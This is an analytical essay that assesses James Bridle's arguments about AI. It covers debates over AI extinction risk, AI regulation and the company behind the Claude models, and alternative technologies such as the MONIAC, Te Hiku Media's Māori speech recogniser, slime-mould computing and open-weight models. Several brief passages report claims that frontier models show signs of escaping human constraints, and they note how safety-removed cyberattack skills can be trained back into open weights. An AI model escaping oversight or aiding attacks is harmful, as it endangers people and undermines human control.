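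The physicist Stephen Hawking gave similar warnings for years. Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel prize for his work on AI, left Google in 2023 to speak more freely about the dangers. In September 2026 he said it was "not unreasonable" to estimate the chance of extinction within a decade at more than 10 per cent.

In November, Qiushi, the theory journal of the Chinese Communist Party, published an essay warning that frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraints and that an intelligence explosion could threaten human survival. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment called its language the strongest on the subject in such an authoritative Chinese outlet.

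The payback explanation cannot account for the fears of Coxon or Hawking, who had no empire to lose. It fits Qiushi a little better, because a ruling party also has a position to protect, and Bridle did mention governments alongside corporations. The diversion explanation fits Qiushi less well, since a Communist Party journal has no obvious reason to shield American companies from criticism. None of this shows that the danger is real, because people in many places can share a mistake, particularly if they have read the same books.

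The science writer Philip Ball argues in *We're all going to die, but not from AI*, an essay in Prospect in October 2026, that the AI industry has set the terms of the debate by presenting itself as a group of geniuses whose creations nobody else can understand. The companies have done this so well, he says, that they now seem to believe it. His account avoids a weakness in Bridle's, because a story can serve the people who tell it even when they are sincere. Ball's account fits Hinton less well, since he gave up a post in the industry to criticise it.

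### Who gains from the warnings?

O'Sullivan claims more firmly than Bridle that talk of future catastrophe diverts attention from present harms, and he calls the shift "neither accidental nor benign". He argues that it casts company heads as humanity's guardians, a role that conveniently requires huge investment, "minimal regulation" and concentrated authority. Meanwhile, present harms continue, such as an Amazon warehouse worker having to take orders from an algorithm. Britain's government did create a body to study extreme risks, but some of his other examples only partly support his claim. He acknowledges that President Biden's executive order on AI mentioned civil rights and labour, and that the European Union's AI Act tries to regulate present harms.

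Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi tested part of this in *Existential Risk Narratives About AI Do Not Distract From Its Immediate Harms* (2025). In experiments with more than 10,000 people in the United States and Britain, some participants read headlines about AI as a threat to humanity, while others read about its present harms, such as bias, or its benefits. The catastrophic headlines made people more worried about catastrophe but no less worried about present harms. Participants were more concerned about present harms throughout. The experiments measured only public opinion, so they don't rule out that these narratives distract lawmakers.

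Companies' requests to lawmakers are better evidence on that point. In June 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for a law that would let the government stop dangerous AI. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* asks for "regulatory authority with teeth", including power to block or deter the deployment of models that pose a significant risk of catastrophe. In November, Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) outlined legislation that would also require risk assessments, outside testing and evaluators inside the laboratories. It would limit the speed of development by making companies wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next. He opposes a general pause, which he considers neither feasible nor desirable.

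This is hard to reconcile with O'Sullivan's "minimal regulation". David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, objected to the November plan for a different reason, calling it "regulatory capture", in which an industry bends the rules to suit itself. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) had predicted in June that critics would accuse the company of trying to lock in its dominance. Sacks's charge is nearly the reverse of Bridle's. In Sacks's account, frightening stories bring regulators in on terms that favour Anthropic, rather than keeping them away as the diversion account holds.

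The details only partly support Sacks. According to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*, the June rules would apply only to developers whose models take more than 10^25 calculations to train and who also meet a size threshold, such as making over $500 million from AI. Small start-ups would be exempt, so the rules would not keep them out of the market. A speed limit is more suspicious because it could help the leading company stay ahead, although it would also slow that company first.

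Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, notes that Anthropic is the company ahead and was preparing to sell shares to the public. He agrees with Amodei that commercial competition makes the risks worse, and concludes that this is a reason not to let the industry police itself. In his newsletter, *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026), Karpf observes that Amodei is very worried, but not enough to delay the share sale.

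Anthropic filed for that sale on 26 October. According to Fortune's report on the filing, a single share, held through a company belonging to the seven co-founders, carries 50.1 per cent of the vote on almost everything except the election of most of the board, which a trust controls. This arrangement fits O'Sullivan's remark about concentrated authority, and it also gives the founders some protection from shareholders who want faster growth. The filing shows that Anthropic has a lot of money at stake, but not that its warnings are false or insincere. A company that cared only about its share price would have little reason to ask for a law that could halt its own training runs, unless it expected the law to hurt its rivals more.

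The companies also got light regulation without frightening anybody. Mascellino (2026) reported in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* that Trump and six AI firms signed a voluntary accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight on 29 September. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." If optimism is enough to win terms like these, companies don't need fears of superintelligence to avoid regulation.

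The claim that fears of superintelligence divert attention from corporate behaviour is most defensible as a complaint about what is on the agenda. The two concerns need not compete, since a critic can dislike the companies and still take catastrophe seriously, as Current Affairs' *If You Think Your Product Could Wipe Out Humanity, It Shouldn’t Exist* does. But Amodei's November principles all concern controlling the most powerful models, and none of them would have kept Lapine's medical photographs out of LAION's collection or Repsol's survey crews out of Epirus.

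## What kinds of technology does Bridle propose instead?

Bridle thinks people who equate intelligence with domination have looked at too few minds, and often illustrates this with a story about gibbons. In a standard test, researchers leave food outside an ape's cage and a stick inside it, and watch whether the ape uses the stick to pull in the food. Chimpanzees, gorillas and orangutans do. For decades, gibbons ignored the sticks, so scientists ranked them below their relatives. Then, as Bridle told Vaughan-Lee, experimenters hung the sticks from the top of the enclosure, and the gibbons immediately took them and got the food. Bridle attributes this to gibbons living in trees and directing their attention upwards.

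In the closest published experiment, Benjamin Beck's *A Study of Problem Solving by Gibbons* (1967), the tools were strings attached to food, and the gibbons succeeded once Beck raised the strings off the floor. Their hands probably mattered more than their attention, because long, hooked fingers are good for grasping branches but bad for picking a string off a flat surface. Both versions support Bridle's view that intelligence is embodied, meaning that what a creature can work out depends partly on its body.

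Bridle says in proto.life's *James Bridle on Their Book "Ways of Being"* (2022) that intelligence also arises in relationships. Two people in conversation may reach an idea that neither had before, and someone who returns to a place may remember things they could not recall elsewhere. The gibbons are a poor example of this, since Bridle told Green Dreamer that they "were intelligent all along". If so, the new arrangement changed only what the scientists could see. Bridle also told proto.life that everything is intelligent, and that people can learn even from a chair. If the word applies to everything, it no longer distinguishes the gibbon from the stick. Bridle may not mind, because they told Green Dreamer that writing the book had made intelligence seem less important to them.

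Bridle wants people to think about technology through its relations with people, other beings and the materials it is made from, and calls this an ecology of technology. Bridle's online conversation with Young is an example. Their voices travelled by radio to a router, then through a cable from Bridle's island to the mainland, and on through buildings full of computers that need air conditioning. Miners had dug up the lithium in the equipment. A person looking at a screen sees none of this. Bridle told Vaughan-Lee that it is mostly critics who point this out, and that engineers should take it into account from the beginning.

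From this Bridle draws three principles: machines should be non-binary, decentralised and "unknowing".

### A computer full of water

Bridle's favourite non-binary computer is the MONIAC, a model of the British economy that the New Zealand economist Bill Phillips built in 1949. The London School of Economics used it for teaching. It is the size of a large refrigerator, and water flows through it in place of money. The water runs down from a tank at the top, through pipes and containers with labels such as "personal savings" and "tax revenue", and a pump returns it to the top. Students turned valves to change tax rates or imports.

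Suppose people spend 80 per cent of any extra income and the other 20 per cent drains into savings. The government opens a valve that adds one litre a minute. That litre comes round again as 0.8 litres of new income, then as 0.64, and so on, until the total flow has risen by 1 ÷ (1 − 0.8), or 5 litres a minute. Economists call this the multiplier, and a student can watch it happen without doing the calculation.

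Bridle likes the MONIAC because anyone standing in front of it can see how it works, which is true of hardly any modern computer. They also like it because it computes with water, which varies continuously. Digital computers turn everything into ones and zeros, and Bridle thinks this loses whatever lies in between and encourages people to sort one another into hierarchies, including hierarchies of gender.

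The first reason is much better than the second. A digital computer can store a water level to more decimal places than anyone could read from the side of a tank. A form offers only "male" and "female" because its designer chose those options, and the same computer could store twenty options or an empty box. The MONIAC also leaves things out, since it has no tank for unpaid housework or forests. Bridle says that it modelled the economy better than anything else at the time and that government departments used versions of it to develop budgets. But most of the dozen or so machines went to universities, though Guatemala's central bank bought one.

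### Open code and people who can read it

Bridle's main example of decentralisation is open-source software, whose code anyone may read, change and reuse. Bridle thinks publishing the code isn't enough, because most people can't read it, so they also want education. They told Young that they teach people to write simple programs to help them feel able to act, rather than to get them jobs. Bridle has taken a similar approach to electricity, learning to wire up solar panels when they were depressed about the climate. In 2025 they told Vermeulen about plans for an energy community, in which neighbours would build renewable power together.

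Bridle says that the web became centralised "by design of the powerful". That is partly true, but a network can also become centralised without anybody planning it. Bridle describes the internet as a scale-free network in which every node has roughly equal weight, but the term means almost the opposite: a few nodes have a huge number of links and most have very few. In *Emergence of Scaling in Random Networks* (1999), Albert-László Barabási and Réka Albert showed how this can happen if new nodes are more likely to link to nodes that already have many links. A web where everyone could read the code would still tend to produce a few dominant sites, so Bridle's principle probably also needs rules on ownership or competition.

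### Turing's oracle

Bridle wants machines built in the spirit of unknowing, the admission that people can't control everything. Bridle's example is a random-number generator. An ordinary program follows fixed steps, so anyone who knows its starting point can predict its "random" numbers. Real unpredictability has to come from outside the program. Britain's ERNIE has picked the winners of Premium Bonds (savings bonds that pay prizes instead of interest) since 1957. It originally used neon tubes. The current through the gas fluctuates unpredictably, and the machine converted the fluctuations into digits.

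Bridle calls this an oracle machine, a term from the mathematician Alan Turing. In 1936 Turing described what he called an automatic machine, which reads and writes symbols on a tape. Each step depends only on the machine's present state and the symbol in front of it. Almost all computers work on this principle. Turing also proved that there are problems no such machine can solve. The best-known is determining whether any given program will eventually stop or run for ever. Suppose a program H could always determine this. Someone could then write a program D that runs H on D itself, then loops for ever if H outputs "stops" and stops if H outputs "loops". H would be wrong about D either way, so H cannot exist.

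Turing introduced the oracle in his doctoral thesis, published in 1939. He imagined giving an automatic machine an oracle, some unspecified means of getting correct answers to a class of problems that the machine could not solve by itself. He said only that the oracle could not be a machine. He then showed that some problems would still be unsolvable, because a version of D that can also consult the oracle defeats any program that tries to predict it. Turing was measuring how hard problems are and had no plan to build anything.

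Bridle uses "oracle" for any computer that takes something from the outside world. A neon tube isn't an oracle in Turing's sense, because it supplies unpredictable digits rather than correct answers. In *Computability by Probabilistic Machines* (1956), Karel de Leeuw, Claude Shannon and colleagues proved that a machine with access to fair coin tosses can't reliably solve any problem it couldn't solve without them. The "choice machine" in Turing's 1936 paper is closer to what Bridle wants, because it stops at certain points until somebody outside makes a choice for it.

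Bridle's definition of an oracle machine also covers far more machines than they suggest. A phone already meets it, because it has a microphone, a camera and usually a circuit that collects electrical noise for encryption, yet Bridle says that 99.9999 per cent of computers are closed automatic machines. Using noise also doesn't make people humble. Britain's Government Actuary tests ERNIE's numbers for every draw, because people will only accept an unpredictable machine if somebody has checked it very carefully.

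### Solidarity

Bridle proposes solidarity as the politics for a world of many intelligences. People find it hard to care about those whose lives they can't imagine, and nobody can imagine being a tree. Bridle told Vaughan-Lee that solidarity doesn't require imagining another being's life. People stand with another being because it shares the planet and also wants to survive and thrive on it.

Bridle wants political decisions to include non-humans on the same level as people. Their proposal draws on the "internet of animals", a network of sensors that tracks how animals move. Bridle described this to Grow by Ginkgo as a form of suffrage. Planners who could see that deer cross a certain valley every autumn might put a road somewhere else. Bridle adds that once people have learned what they need, they should erase the data, stop monitoring and leave large areas alone.

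The sensors would show where the deer go, but a person would still have to decide what that means and how much it counts against a shorter drive to hospital. Solidarity is also little help when two beings want incompatible things, as a wolf and a sheep do. Bridle concedes some of this, telling Grow by Ginkgo that people will always farm and use other beings, and asking only that they do it with more care and share the benefits.

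### Te Hiku Media

The best working example of what Bridle wants is a speech recogniser for te reo Māori, the Māori language, which Bridle praised in *The stupidity of AI*. Te Hiku Media, a tribal radio station in the far north of New Zealand, built it. According to Numlock News, 90 per cent of Māori schoolchildren spoke the language in 1913, but only 12 per cent of Māori did in 1985. The station has archived its broadcasts since 1990. According to 1619 Education, Peter-Lucas Jones became its chief executive in 2012, when he and his partner Keoni Mahelona moved back to Jones's home town of Kaitāia.

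A speech recogniser learns from recordings paired with written text, and hardly any existed in Māori, so the station asked the community for some. Within ten days, about 2,500 people had made 200,000 recordings, totalling 310 hours. Te Hiku used them to train a model that was 86 per cent accurate.

Te Hiku restricts use of the recordings through the Kaitiakitanga licence, which it wrote and named after the Māori word for guardianship. Under the licence, the station looks after the data for the people it came from and lets others use it only in ways that benefit Māori. An open-source licence would let anyone use the material for any purpose. Te Hiku's reason is clear from its language project's response to Whisper, OpenAI's speech recogniser. The project, which Willison quotes in *OpenAI's Whisper is another case study in Colonisation*, asked where OpenAI had got its indigenous data and who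 had given it the right to build on them. Bridle's best example therefore restricts access, although opening it up is part of Bridle's principle of decentralisation. The two are consistent only if decentralisation means that a community controls its own tools, not that everyone gets a copy.

Te Hiku then increased its training data from about 400 hours to 5,000, and the word error rate on its own benchmark fell from 27 per cent to 10, according to Leoni, Steven and colleagues (2024) in *Solving Failure Modes in the Creation of Trustworthy Language Technologies*. The word error rate counts wrong, missing and extra words as a share of the words spoken.

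One new version of the model scored better than its predecessor but made spelling errors that the score did not reveal. Many speakers in the region pronounce "wh" as "h", so that *whakamua*, "forward", sounds like *hakamua*. Earlier versions had spelled the word correctly, but the new one sometimes wrote *haka mua*, which is gibberish. The station's language specialists refused to release it. The team suspected that 930 hours of added English had trained the model to write every "h" sound as "h". They fixed the problem with about 90 hours of regional Māori speech and more than 500 hours of synthetic speech that switched between languages.

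OpenAI had a similar choice with GPT-4o and launched it despite its expert testers' doubts. Te Hiku's specialists could say no, and they answered to the people whose speech the model had got wrong. This is good evidence for Bridle's view that it matters who builds a system. But Te Hiku's work is also evidence that small groups still depend on big ones. Te Hiku began with software from Mozilla, the non-profit behind the Firefox browser, and moved to a version of a newer design from Nvidia, the world's leading maker of AI chips.

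### Can a slime mould beat a supercomputer?

Bridle told Young that slime moulds solve the travelling salesman problem better than "any of our greatest supercomputers". The problem is to find the shortest round trip that visits every city on a map once. For n cities there are (n − 1)! ÷ 2 possible trips, or 3 for four cities, 2,520 for eight and about 60 million billion for twenty.

Zhu, Kim and colleagues (2018), in *Remarkable problem-solving ability of unicellular amoeboid organism and its mechanism*, gave the problem to single-celled slime moulds weighing about 12 milligrams. Each mould sat in the middle of a chip with 64 narrow lanes around it. Each lane stood for one city at one position in the trip, so a branch growing into lane C1 meant "visit C first". Slime moulds grow towards food and shrink from light. Every six seconds a computer checked the mould's shape and lit up lanes where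 growth would repeat a city, put two cities in the same position or make the trip too long. On every map the shortest trip had a length of 100 and the longest 200.

| Cities | Possible trips | Average search, minutes | Shortest trip found | Average trip found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 3 | 21.6 | 100 | 142.0 |
| 5 | 12 | 24.9 | 112 | 129.2 |
| 6 | 60 | 34.9 | 100 | 133.3 |
| 7 | 360 | 39.6 | 121 | 137.6 |
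| 8 | 2,520 | 45.9 | 117 | 133.8 |

Bridle's claim is far from correct. With eight cities, 21 of 23 moulds found a valid trip, but none found the shortest. A laptop can check all 2,520 possible trips in far less than a second, and by 2006 researchers using conventional computers had found a route through 85,900 points and proved that it was the shortest.

The experiment's interesting finding was that search time rose roughly linearly with the number of cities, while the number of possible trips grew much faster, and the trips didn't get worse. At eight cities they averaged 134, compared with 149 for trips picked at random. But the timing ended at the first valid trip, whatever its quality, and a computer can also produce a random trip in time that grows linearly. The chip needs a lane for every pairing of city and position, so a thousand cities would require a million lanes. The mould also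 had help from a computer that stored all the distances.

*Amoeba-inspired analog electronic computing system integrating resistance crossbar* (2020) takes the idea further, describing a circuit that imitates the mould's behaviour and finds good routes in time proportional to the number of cities. This supports a more modest version of Bridle's case, that other creatures can suggest new kinds of computer.

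### What passes between trees

Bridle uses forests as a model of cooperation. In 2024 Bridle called them superorganisms whose members cooperate more often than they compete for resources. Bridle also told Vaughan-Lee that trees and fungi "are communicating at all times". Fungi grow on tree roots and exchange minerals for sugar, and one fungus can connect two trees, but there is dispute over how much passes from tree to tree and whether it helps them.

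Researchers test whether trees share carbon through fungal networks by giving one tree carbon dioxide that contains a rare form of carbon and looking for that carbon in its neighbours. If they find it, it may have travelled through a fungus, or it may have leaked from the roots into the soil, where the neighbour picked it up. In a 2023 review, Justine Karst, Melanie Jones and Jason Hoeksema examined three popular claims about these networks. They found too little evidence that the networks are widespread in forests, or that seedlings do better because of what they receive through them. They found no published field evidence that mature trees use the networks to favour their own offspring. They also found that scientists tended to cite the positive results.

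Klein, Rog and colleagues (2023), in *Belowground carbon transfer across mycorrhizal networks among trees*, replied that researchers had demonstrated carbon transfer in the laboratory more than half a century ago and later in the field, and that there is evidence that it matters ecologically. A 2026 review, *Fungi between threat and promise*, sides mostly with the sceptics, though it does not deny that the networks exist. It notes that biologists now think the networks act as "socialist" helpers under some conditions and more like "capitalist" markets under others, with each partner choosing the best deal. We therefore can't conclude from forests that cooperation is nature's normal way of working. An engineer may still have good reasons to build a cooperative network, but those reasons will have to concern people and computers.

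Bridle's example of animals and machines working together is also weaker than it sounds. Bridle told Vermeulen that researchers in Italy had put sensors on goats and sheep, and that machine learning on the data makes it possible to predict earthquakes, but nobody can yet issue reliable warnings this way. Martin Wikelski and colleagues reported in 2020 that farm animals near an Italian earthquake zone became unusually active in the hours before tremors. But a 2018 review by Heiko Woith and colleagues of about 700 reports of strange animal behaviour before earthquakes found that most were anecdotes, and that hardly anyone had watched the animals long enough to know how often they behave strangely when no earthquake follows.

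### Can decentralisation reach the most powerful AI?

Te Hiku's model does one job, usually in one language and sometimes in two. The most capable general models cost far more to train than a radio station could afford. The nearest thing to a decentralised version is an open-weight model, but the best of these also come from large companies. According to Sebastian Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, the leading open-weight model on one independent index as of 3 December 2026 was Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot.

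Downloading such a model gives people some independence. Moonshot can't withdraw it, raise its price or read what they type into it, and outside researchers can experiment on it, as Redwood Research did with an earlier Kimi model. But running it takes powerful hardware. Kimi K2, from 2025, has a trillion parameters, which at half a byte each take up 500 gigabytes of memory, about thirty times what an ordinary laptop has. Users also depend on Moonshot for new versions. *The Business Times* reported in November that the company expects the gap between its major releases to double to a year or more if it loses access to Nvidia chips in overseas data centres.

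Open weights also fail Bridle's test of legibility. Someone who learns to program can read open-source code and see what it does. But a model's weights are a vast list of numbers, and even the engineers who trained it can't tell from them why it gave a certain answer.

Misuse is another concern. When Moonshot released Kimi K3.1 Pro in October, it said it had removed material about cyberattacks from the training data. The Next Web reported that this lowered the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5 per cent to 81, but its predecessor had scored 33. Removing the material therefore reversed less than a fifth of the gain. Moonshot published the weights on 4 November, and anyone with enough computing power can now train the missing material back in. A company that rents out a closed model can at least cut off a customer who uses it to attack a hospital.

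That is an argument against giving everyone the most dangerous abilities, and it doesn't apply to most of what Bridle recommends, such as a Māori speech recogniser, which is not much use to a hacker. But decentralisation still can't be a rule for all technology, because for some systems the choice is between trusting a few companies and trusting everybody.

### Different tools

Bridle would probably answer that they never wanted everyone to have a copy of corporate AI. When Grow by Ginkgo asked what an AI modelled on an octopus or a forest would look like, Bridle described Server Farm, a long-term project in which computers, fungi, plants and animals would work together on narrow problems. Participants would join by "invitation, rather than command", though Bridle was "not entirely sure yet" how to invite a fungus. Prospect reported a related plan for a computing system that uses rare plants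 from northern Greece, which take up metal from the soil.

The work Bridle has finished is more modest. In *More-Than-Human Aesthetics*, Bridle (2024) recalls describing their scrap wood to an AI and asking it how to make a chair. They hoped for a combination they would never have thought of, but got a very simple chair, like one imagined by someone who had only read about chairs. Still, working out how to follow the instructions slightly improved their carpentry. Bridle wants all tools to improve their users like this, and calls the relationship commensalism, which they define as one where both sides gain. Biologists use the word when one side gains and the other is unaffected, which fits the chair better because, by Bridle's account, the AI learned nothing.

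Bridle doesn't expect such projects to change the world by themselves. Bridle told Grow by Ginkgo that making things builds "capacity and agency", which makes larger changes more likely. Bridle, who now goes by "writer, artist, and carpenter", also has a forthcoming book about learning to build in uncertain times. In *How to Survive Artificial Intelligence*, Griziotti (2026) is similarly modest about data cooperatives and community-run networks, which he considers fragile and partial.

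Bridle's answer is consistent, and Te Hiku shows that alternative tools can be good. But choosing a different tool protects people only from the tools it replaces. A Māori speaker who uses only Te Hiku's software can still lose a job to a company's AI, and somebody else's AI agent can still break into the local hospital's computers.
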